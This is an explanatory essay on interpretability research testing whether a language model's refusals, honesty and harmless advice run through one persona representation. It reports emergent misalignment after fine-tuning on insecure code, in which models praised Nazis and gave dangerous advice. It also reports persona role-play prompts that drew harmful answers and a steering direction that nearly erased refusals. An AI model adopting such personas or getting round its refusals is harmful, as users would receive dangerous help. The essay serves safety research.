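# Testing whether a language model's safe behavior runs through a general persona representation

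## Personas, activation directions and the claim being tested

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time, and the chat assistants that companies build on them tend to behave safely in several distinct ways. For example, the same assistant might refuse to help one user make a weapon, admit a calculation mistake that another user points out, and give careful advice to a third who describes chest pain, including the advice to see a doctor soon. Developers can test refusal, honesty and harmless advice separately, but the scores don't show whether the three behaviors have one cause or three.

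The refusal, the admission and the careful advice could all follow from a single representation, somewhere in the model's computation, of what kind of character is speaking, such as a conscientious and honest assistant. Training could instead have built a separate mechanism for each behavior, with the mechanisms merely tending to be active together. Both arrangements can produce identical transcripts, so to tell them apart, researchers change the model's internal state and observe which behaviors change.

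### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the list that runs through the whole stack the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream is a running sum. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. The stream may have a few hundred entries per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

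Each layer makes two additions. Write h for the residual-stream activation at one token:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Every later step reads from the stream, so editing it partway through can change what the model writes next.

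A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties such as politeness vary along directions. On this view, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present, plus a remainder the chosen concepts do not explain.

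To find a direction, researchers set up a contrast: two conditions that differ in the property of interest. They run the model on both, average the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one mean from the other:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Dividing v by its own length gives a vector of length one, v̂ = v/‖v‖.

The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two conditions. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that it isolates the target only when the other components have similar means on both sides. They derived a direction that controls answer format by running the same math problems with and without a formatting instruction, so little else differed. For a safety direction, they compared 100 examples from a benign dataset with 100 from a harmful one, and those presumably also differ in topic and vocabulary. A direction from the safety contrast could encode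 "this request is dangerous" as easily as "this speaker is careful". The same concern applies to any direction labeled a persona.

With a direction in hand, there are two basic edits. Steering adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

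Here h·v̂ is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v̂. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the same operation as a projection onto the orthogonal complement, which leaves the part of h perpendicular to v̂ unchanged.

In a two-dimensional example, if the two averages are (5, 1) and (2, 1), then v = (3, 0) and v̂ = (1, 0). For an activation h = (4, 7), steering with α = 2 gives (10, 7) and ablation gives (0, 7), so both edits change only the first coordinate.

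In a real model, pushing activations too far along a direction damages unrelated abilities, so Zhu and Zhu chose layers and strengths that preserved at least 80% of the model's score on a general test. They also found that pushing at a single token often had much of the effect of pushing at every token, because activations at later tokens depend on the altered one.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are perpendicular. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model toward several values at once, starts from the observation that contrasts for different values can yield similar vectors. If the vectors for refusal and honesty were nearly parallel, they could have a shared cause, or the two contrasts could have the same accidental flaw, such as longer answers on the "good" side of each.

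### What researchers mean by a persona

"Persona" has no settled meaning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) notes that the literature uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". The paper treats a persona as a behavioral disposition with a description and a scoring rubric, so "evil" and "humorous" both count. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) uses 275 whole characters and extracts a direction that separates the default assistant from the rest.

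A model could have a direction for one trait without having a unified character. The question about a common cause therefore requires a broader definition of a persona, as a consistent character that a model expresses across different topics and tasks. A persona representation is an internal state that encodes which character the model is expressing and that later computation uses. The second condition is needed because a state can encode the character without affecting later computation.

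The usual method for finding a trait direction, or "persona vector", comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). Moskvoretskii and colleagues build on it. They write one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model generates answers under each. A second model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail on either score. They then average the activations over the generated tokens for each prompt and take the difference between the two averages. Because this method contrasts the model's own replies, it comes closer to capturing who is speaking than a contrast between harmful and harmless requests does. But cruel answers also use different words from kind ones, so the confound is smaller but still present.

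### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) offers a two-stage explanation of why a language model would contain a character. The first stage is pre-training, in which a network learns to predict an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some model of them. For example, to continue a story in which David must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, the network has to represent something of David's motives. Pre-training thus teaches the network to simulate many characters, human and fictional, including some machines.

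In the second stage, post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the network so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. According to the persona selection model, this selects and refines one character from the network's existing repertoire, and that character's traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. The idea is not presented as new, since several earlier writers had proposed it in other forms.

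The model also predicts that training the Assistant on any reply to a prompt will make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much behavior the Assistant character accounts for, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask, and the network behind it has goals of its own. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters it simulates. An intermediate view is that the network has a simple routing mechanism that selects among characters. They think some of the current evidence is suggestive, but that it does not settle the question. In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a text in which a *user* flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request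 for help with a mass poisoning. The model continued the user's line with the outcome that selects the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds across many variants of the setup.

Their discussion includes a relaxed version of the simulator view, in which post-training can add lightweight parts, such as a filter that screens out sexual content before it reaches the user. If refusals worked like that filter, the persona selection model would still be roughly right about most of the assistant's conduct, but refusal would have its own mechanism. The persona selection model could also be roughly right if the network stored the character as many loosely connected traits. So the claim that a single persona representation drives several safe behaviors is stronger than the persona selection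 model, and evidence for that model does not automatically support the claim.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent interest in personas goes back to an accidental discovery. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting models misbehaved far outside programming. The models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This pattern of broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

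The control experiments are the basis for explaining the result in terms of character. One control paired the same requests with secure code and produced no broad misalignment, which rules out coding practice by itself as the cause. The other kept the same insecure replies and changed only the users' messages, so that they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions either.

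Both insecure datasets trained the network to produce the same code, so they should have done similar damage if the code itself were the cause. The teaching version changes what the code implies about whoever wrote it. Someone who slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's work is probably malicious or at best indifferent, while someone who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful. Marks and colleagues read the original dataset as evidence that the Assistant is a bad character, and the teaching version as evidence only that it follows instructions.

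Training on the teaching version removes most of the broad misalignment under ordinary questioning, but in at least one model a context that resembles the training data can still trigger some. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as those trained on the same code without the teaching frame, and a short system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brings back some broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues reran the comparison with seven fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1. Misalignment stayed near zero on the standard questions but rose to 7.1% on average when they wrapped the same questions in language that resembled the teaching data. In GPT-4o it reached only 0.3% with the wrapped questions. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that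 models can learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only when certain cues do.

The persona account's explanation of the original finding also deserves some caution. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no ill intent, so if the fine-tuned models had turned out sloppy but otherwise decent, a persona theorist could have explained that equally well. A flaw in every reply does look more like intent than carelessness, which weakens this objection. Still, the explanation came after the result, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would.

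Even so, a shared persona became a serious candidate because training on one behavior also changed several others with no obvious connection to it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the effect beyond code. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or mathematics produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not.

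The same team, at OpenAI, then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They found a feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In pre-training text, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature.

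If unsafe behaviors occur together, safe ones might too, but a bad character that disrupts several safe behaviors at once does not show that a good character normally sustains them. Each safe behavior could depend on a separate mechanism, and the bad character could disrupt all of them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this premise in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reason that harmfulness should not vary with distance in this way if fine-tuning had changed the model's whole character.

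They also questioned whether different misaligned models share a direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Ablating the medical direction in the medical model cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction in the same model raised the rate to 15.28%.

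This is strong evidence against one universal "evil" direction but weaker evidence against characters as such. For comparison, Li and colleagues prompted ordinary models to act evil and found almost no relation between distance and harmfulness on average (−0.08), though the values ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the prompted character showed about the same gradient as the fine-tuned model (−0.65). A conditional persona, which appears when a prompt resembles the training data, would also produce this kind of gradient.

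### Persona directions before post-training

If post-training selects a character from an existing stock, traces of that stock should be present before post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The directions continued to change after that first 0.22%, when their cosine similarity to their counterparts at the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that most of its "evil" directions from before the late stages of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version. Lu and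 colleagues, who studied whole characters, found nearly the same main axes of variation in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B.

Representations of character traits therefore start forming before post-training, as the persona selection model implies, but they form at different times. In OLMo-3, the steering effect for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the effect for humor had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. A single state might later come to control these traits, or they might stay separate.

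The claim being tested is that one internal state, which encodes the character a model is expressing, drives its refusals, its honesty and its harmless advice. If so, changing this state should shift all three across topics, languages and formats, while an equally large random change should not. The claim, if true, would give some reason to expect safe behavior in untested cases.

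## What it means for a persona to mediate safe behavior

A mediator is an internal variable through which a cause affects behavior. Suppose a long role-play prompt makes a model give fewer safe answers and also shifts the model's persona representation. The shift might cause the unsafe answers, or the prompt might cause both separately. To find out whether the persona representation is a mediator, researchers have to change it while keeping the prompt the same.

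### Restoring one variable

The method for this, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) explains it with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, and a doctor deciding whether to discourage aspirin needs to know how much of the benefit comes from each effect.

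For a language model, the context takes the place of the drug and the persona takes the place of the aspirin. Write x₀ for an ordinary context and x₁ for one that weakens safe behavior. Let M(x) be the value of the persona coordinate (the activation's extent along a persona direction) in context x, and let Y(x, m) be the share of safe answers in context x when the coordinate has the value m. Then:

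total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

indirect effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₁, M(x₀))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because Y(x₁, M(x₀)) cancels. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also defines the indirect effect with the treatment held at x₁.

The quantity that cancels is also the one that requires an experiment. Researchers run the model in the ordinary context and record the coordinate, c₀. They then run it in the harmful context and set the coordinate, and nothing else, to the recorded value:

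h ← h + (c₀ − h·v̂)v̂

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this formula in slightly different notation. Unlike steering, which adds a fixed amount, this edit adds whatever amount restores the coordinate to its value in the ordinary run. If h = (4, 7), v̂ = (1, 0) and the first coordinate was 9 in the ordinary run, the edited state is (9, 7).

In an invented example, a model gives harmless advice 95% of the time in an ordinary context and 35% of the time in a role-play. Restoring the persona coordinate during the role-play raises the rate to 77%. The coordinate therefore mediates 42 of the 60 lost percentage points, or 70% of the drop, and something else accounts for the other 18. When the researcher repeats the experiment with honesty, restoring the coordinate barely helps.

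| Behavior | Ordinary context | Role-play | Role-play with coordinate restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless advice | 95% | 35% | 77% | 42 of 60 points |
| Honesty | 90% | 50% | 54% | 4 of 40 points |

Together, the two results suggest that this coordinate mediates most of the damage to the advice but little of the damage to the other behavior. That counts against a common cause, unless the coordinate captures only part of the persona representation. If the common-cause claim is right, the same restoration should recover a large share of the loss in every behavior. Someone who tested only the advice might have concluded that the persona mediates safe behavior.

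### Restoring and breaking can disagree

Pearl's own definition of the indirect effect instead keeps the ordinary context and inserts the altered mediator, which gives Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)). The two versions agree in a linear system but can differ in neural networks, which are not linear. If inserting the altered coordinate lowered harmless advice only from 95% to 85%, the indirect effect would be 10 points under this definition, compared with 42 from the restoration, and both figures would be correct.

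Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain the difference between two tests that copy activations from one run of a model into another. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring a behavior back, and breaking it tests whether the behavior needs it. Suppose that either a conscientious persona or a recognition of danger is enough on its own to produce a refusal, and that a role-play disables both. Restoring the persona brings refusals back, but breaking it in an ordinary context changes nothing, because the recognition of danger still works. If refusal needs both, breaking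 either one stops refusals, and restoring only one doesn't bring them back.

Networks also contain backup components that become active when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. So if breaking the persona coordinate has only a small effect, the persona may matter little, or other components may have taken over its role.

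### Mediation in language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers then kept the word "nurse" but gave chosen neurons the values they would have had with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

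In the small version of GPT-2, changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time summed to 4.0. A persona spread over many coordinates could therefore look unimportant if researchers tested each coordinate alone.

Y(x₁, M(x₀)), which combines the context of one situation with the mediator of another, is easier to determine for a network than for a patient. No clinic can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so estimating this quantity in medicine takes strong assumptions, in particular that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. As Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can run a trained network on the same sentence under any intervention they like, so they can compute the quantity directly.

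That advantage disappears when researchers measure the mediator without setting it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined how steering changes the rate at which Gemma 3 27B declines to answer. Shifts in the model's confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and some direct effect remained. But the analysis measured those shifts rather than setting them, so the share could have been inflated if steering also changed something else that affected both confidence and abstention.

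Setting the mediator is difficult once a model starts writing a different answer, because its tokens no longer line up with those of the ordinary run and there is no exact value to copy at each position. Researchers have to restore an average or edit only the prompt. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts they used.

A more serious problem, which Makelov and colleagues demonstrate, is that an edit can work by a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the state is (2, 0) in the ordinary run and (0, 0) in the role-play, and later layers use only the second number, which is the same in both runs. Restoring the role-play state's coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 to its ordinary value gives (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, so the behavior changes, even though the role-play's own change to this state had no effect on behavior.

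Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose exposing such cases by using a copy of the whole state from the ordinary run, at the same place, as a reference point. In the two-number example this gives (2, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the behavior doesn't change. In the invented example, a recovery of 42 points would be believable if copying the whole state recovered 50, and suspicious if copying it recovered 20.

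They also found that directions trained to produce a large effect often exceeded the effect of copying the whole state, and that most of the excess vanished when they instead trained the directions to match the effect the network itself produces. Researchers usually compute persona directions from averages, so this problem should be milder for those directions. But trying many layers and keeping the one that changes behavior most also selects for large effects.

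### Four rival explanations

Even a clean restoration shows only that something along the chosen direction matters. At least four explanations other than a general persona can also account for several safe behaviors rising and falling together.

The main alternative to persona mediation is the separate-mechanisms explanation, that each behavior has its own mechanism and these mechanisms are merely active together. There is some reason to take this seriously for refusal. Marks and colleagues note that a small fraction of a chat model's features (under 1% in one study) appear only after post-training, and that these often concern behaviors such as refusal and responses to false information. They leave open whether such features extend the Assistant character or are something new.

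A shared upstream trigger could have the same result. If the network recognizes that a request is dangerous, that recognition might separately cause a refusal, a more careful tone and a shift in the persona representation. A mediation test can detect this, because restoring the persona would then have no effect on refusals. However, if the "persona" direction is mislabeled and really encodes danger, the test can't detect the error, because restoring the direction will bring back everything that depends on recognizing danger, including refusals.

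Marks and colleagues describe a case that fits a trigger of this sort. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about producing a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. They also suggest that the Assistant's traits may instead leak into text that isn't in the Assistant's voice.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) raise the related question of whether a refusal is triggered by a concept of toxicity or by superficial signs, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. They expect a refusal that depends on the concept to generalize much more safely.

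The common factor could also lie downstream, in the style of the output. A direction that makes text sound cautious and apologetic might raise scores for refusal, honesty and careful advice without changing what the model is willing to reveal. The scoring method therefore matters a great deal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used a detector that looks for refusal phrases in the first 500 characters, among other measures. In one condition, an automated judge flagged 98.1% of the outputs as unsafe, while another put the rate of successful attacks at 0.8%.

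Finally, the edit may just damage the model. When Zhong and Li added a "compliant" persona direction to Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the outputs were real compliance. Another 56.2% were degenerate, a label that covers incoherent text. Matched controls, which make the same edit with a random direction of equal size, help to rule out damage but do much less to rule out the other three explanations.

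Some definitions of a persona don't distinguish between these possibilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies malicious personas, defines latent personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". This definition is reasonable for predicting behavior, since a model that shows some traits in the collection will probably show the rest. But the traits would be correlated whether they had one cause or several, so finding a persona in this sense doesn't show whether it mediates safe behavior.

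### A toy model with two separate mechanisms

Suppose refusal depends on the dot product h·a, which measures how far the state h extends along a unit vector a, and honesty depends on h·b, where b is another unit vector. Call these dot products the two readings. In ordinary use, both mechanisms are active and h = a + b.

In the first case, a and b are orthogonal, so both readings are 1. A researcher compares conditions in which the model behaves safely (h = a + b) with conditions in which it doesn't (h = 0). The difference is a + b, which the researcher divides by its length, √2, to get u = (a + b)/√2 and labels "the persona direction".

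Steering by −α along u changes each reading to

1 − α/√2 ≈ 1 − 0.71α

so refusal and honesty weaken in step. Ablating u removes the whole state, since h lies entirely along u, and both readings drop to zero. Restoration works too. If a role-play reduces the state to 0, setting the u coordinate back to √2 gives a + b again, and both behaviors recover completely.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with a. Steering by −α along the random vector moves each mechanism's reading by only about 0.016α. So the two mechanisms pass the steering, ablation and mediation tests, all with a matched random control, even though they are unconnected.

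A selective edit does separate them. Ablating a takes refusal to 0 and leaves honesty at 1.

The case is harder when the vectors overlap. Suppose their cosine is 0.6. Each reading now starts at 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, because each mechanism also picks up part of the other's vector. Ablating a takes refusal to 0 and cuts honesty to

1.6 − (1.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

This comes entirely from the overlap, though it looks like evidence of a common cause. The overlap also makes the traits correlated, so training that adds another a to the state raises refusal by 1 and honesty by 0.6.

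Removing only the part of a that is perpendicular to b solves this. That part is a − 0.6b, which has length 0.8, and the state extends 0.8 along it. Removing it lowers refusal to 1.6 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.96 and leaves honesty at 1.6.

If both behaviors read a single vector c, no edit can change one without the other, because any change to h·c affects both readings equally and a change perpendicular to c affects neither. Finding a direction that changes only one behavior is therefore evidence for separate mechanisms. Failing to find one is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, since the search may have missed it.

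In real models, an edit can affect one behavior and not another even when both have the same cause. One reason is that behaviors can have different thresholds. If refusal requires a shared reading above 1.2 and honesty requires only 0.5, lowering the reading from 1.6 to 1.0 stops refusal but not honesty. No edit to that reading could stop honesty but not refusal, so a dissociation in both directions is much more convincing evidence of separate causes than a dissociation in one. The other reason is that a persona representation might drive both behaviors through pathways that split in later layers. An edit made after the split would be selective, but that wouldn't be evidence against a common cause.

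### Evidence from bad personas

Much of the best evidence about personas concerns misbehavior. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models to near their original rates.

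None of this shows that a good persona normally sustains safe behavior. By analogy, alcohol impairs speech, balance and judgment together, and sobering up restores all three, but no single "sobriety" mechanism produces them.

The toy model can also show this. Let refusal have strength r − p and honesty have strength s − p, where r and s come from separate mechanisms and p measures how active a bad persona is. Normally r = s = 1 and p = 0. Fine-tuning that raises p to 1 reduces both behaviors to zero, and returning p to 0 restores both. The bad persona therefore mediates all of the *loss* of safe behavior, but it contributes nothing to the original model's safe behavior because it is inactive there.

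The invented example has the same weakness. The role-play might have installed a bad character, and restoring the coordinate might only have removed it.

Zhong and Li's main result also concerns this kind of loss. After they added the compliant direction, projecting it out again at the same layer returned the refusal rate to 96.8%, while a random projection left it at 1.6%. They conclude that persona gates refusal, but the projection largely cancels what they had just added. It also removes whatever the model normally has along that direction at that layer, and the model still refused at nearly its usual rate. The compliant persona can block refusals, but this experiment gives no evidence that ordinary refusals depend on a persona.

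Vetter and colleagues come closer to providing the missing evidence. In their models, misalignment fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas and deception and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. If an assistant persona normally sustains safe behavior, its features should weaken when that behavior fails. But they could also weaken as a side effect, while the bad persona causes the unsafe behavior.

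One result from Wang and colleagues is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. They tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which was trained without refusals and rewarded for answering every request. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of failures in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. So a model can behave decently on most other questions without refusal training. A defender of the persona view could reply that this model plays a decent character who never refuses.

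To get more direct evidence, researchers would need to weaken the assistant persona of an ordinary, well-behaved model without replacing it with a malicious one. They would then check whether refusal, honesty and harmless advice all decline while general ability does not.

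## Steering many behaviors with one direction

Steering is the simplest way to attempt such an experiment. A researcher extracts a direction from one contrast, adds or subtracts it while the model runs, and scores behaviors that weren't used to extract it. Suppose the direction comes from answers to questions about work and friendship. If it encodes a persona that governs safe behavior, steering with it should also change whether the model refuses requests, answers honestly and gives harmless advice.

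The test is much weaker for behaviors that were used to compute the direction. For example, a direction computed from refusals and compliant replies will probably change refusals whether or not the model has anything like a persona.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With a language model's help, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They asked every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

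A judge model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identified as an AI), and no role-play. The researchers dropped the answers with no role-play and averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model. They also collected 1,200 answers from the default Assistant, using the same questions with a neutral system prompt or no system prompt.

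They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Roles fell in nearly the same places along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, while later components were less similar across models. The default Assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On the other leading components it was somewhere in the middle.

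The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference of averages:

a = (mean default-Assistant activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

Steering along the axis changes which character the model plays. The researchers assigned the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role still introduced itself as Qwen, a language model. With mild steering away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

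For the new behavior, compliance with harmful requests, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply and then asked it for something harmful. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the persona. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers substantially. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an extremist who wanted to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that this kind of steering also works in other languages, reducing harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9% across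 nine of them.

This result supports the persona account, since the extraction questions were about character and the test was about harm. However, the roles include smugglers and saboteurs, so the contrast already contains some difference in morals. The models tested had also already been prompted into a bad character. Steering them away from the Assistant raised the harmful rate only slightly, but that rate was already 65% or more and had little room to rise. A stronger test would start from the ordinary model, which has a harmful rate of a few percent, and see whether steering it away from the Assistant is enough to make it unsafe.

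### Persona drift and activation capping

Models can also move away from the Assistant end of the axis without being asked to. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They call this persona drift. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from its previous position poorly (0.10). So the position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, rather than sliding gradually as the term "drift" suggests. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 frontier models and found drift in long agentic coding sessions, mainly in identity and tone, so coding may prevent drift less reliably than Lu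 and colleagues' results suggested.

To test whether drift matters for safety, the researchers assigned a role and asked an unrelated question in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second, using 2,750 first turns and 440 harmful requests. The position on the axis in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers from near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Farther out, the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures distance from the Assistant, and representing which character is speaking would take more than this one coordinate.

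The same study introduced activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − min(h·v̂ − τ, 0) v̂

Here v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If h·v̂ is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If h·v̂ is below τ, the edit raises it to τ. With v̂ = (1, 0) and τ = 6, the state (9, 7) stays the same and (4, 7) becomes (6, 7).

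The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile, roughly the Assistant's average, of the values they recorded while the models played the Assistant and other roles. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

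They also replayed a few long conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped model recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and capped Qwen hedged. The same edit that blocked harmful compliance also made advice more careful and reduced flattery, as a common cause would predict. But the researchers read and interpreted these conversations individually, and the large-scale tests produced a single score for harm and none for honesty.

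### Persona vectors for single traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). They used these vectors to detect changes in a model's character after fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent such changes. A test for a common cause would measure whether steering with one trait's vector also changes the other traits, and by how much.

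*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 at six steering strengths. Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and "intractable" if it started low and barely moved or if the method produced no usable vector.

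| Domain | Traits | Mean gain, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician behavior | 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Agentic work | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Steering worked best on exaggerated or undesirable styles, and hyperbole was the most steerable in both models. Steering hardly changed traits that the models already showed, which in both models included all nine agentic traits, such as "ethical".

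Steering may still be able to change default traits. A trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, and Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction, which is the direction that matters for safe behavior. To test whether a model's honesty depends on a conscientious persona, a researcher has to subtract conscientiousness and see what else declines.

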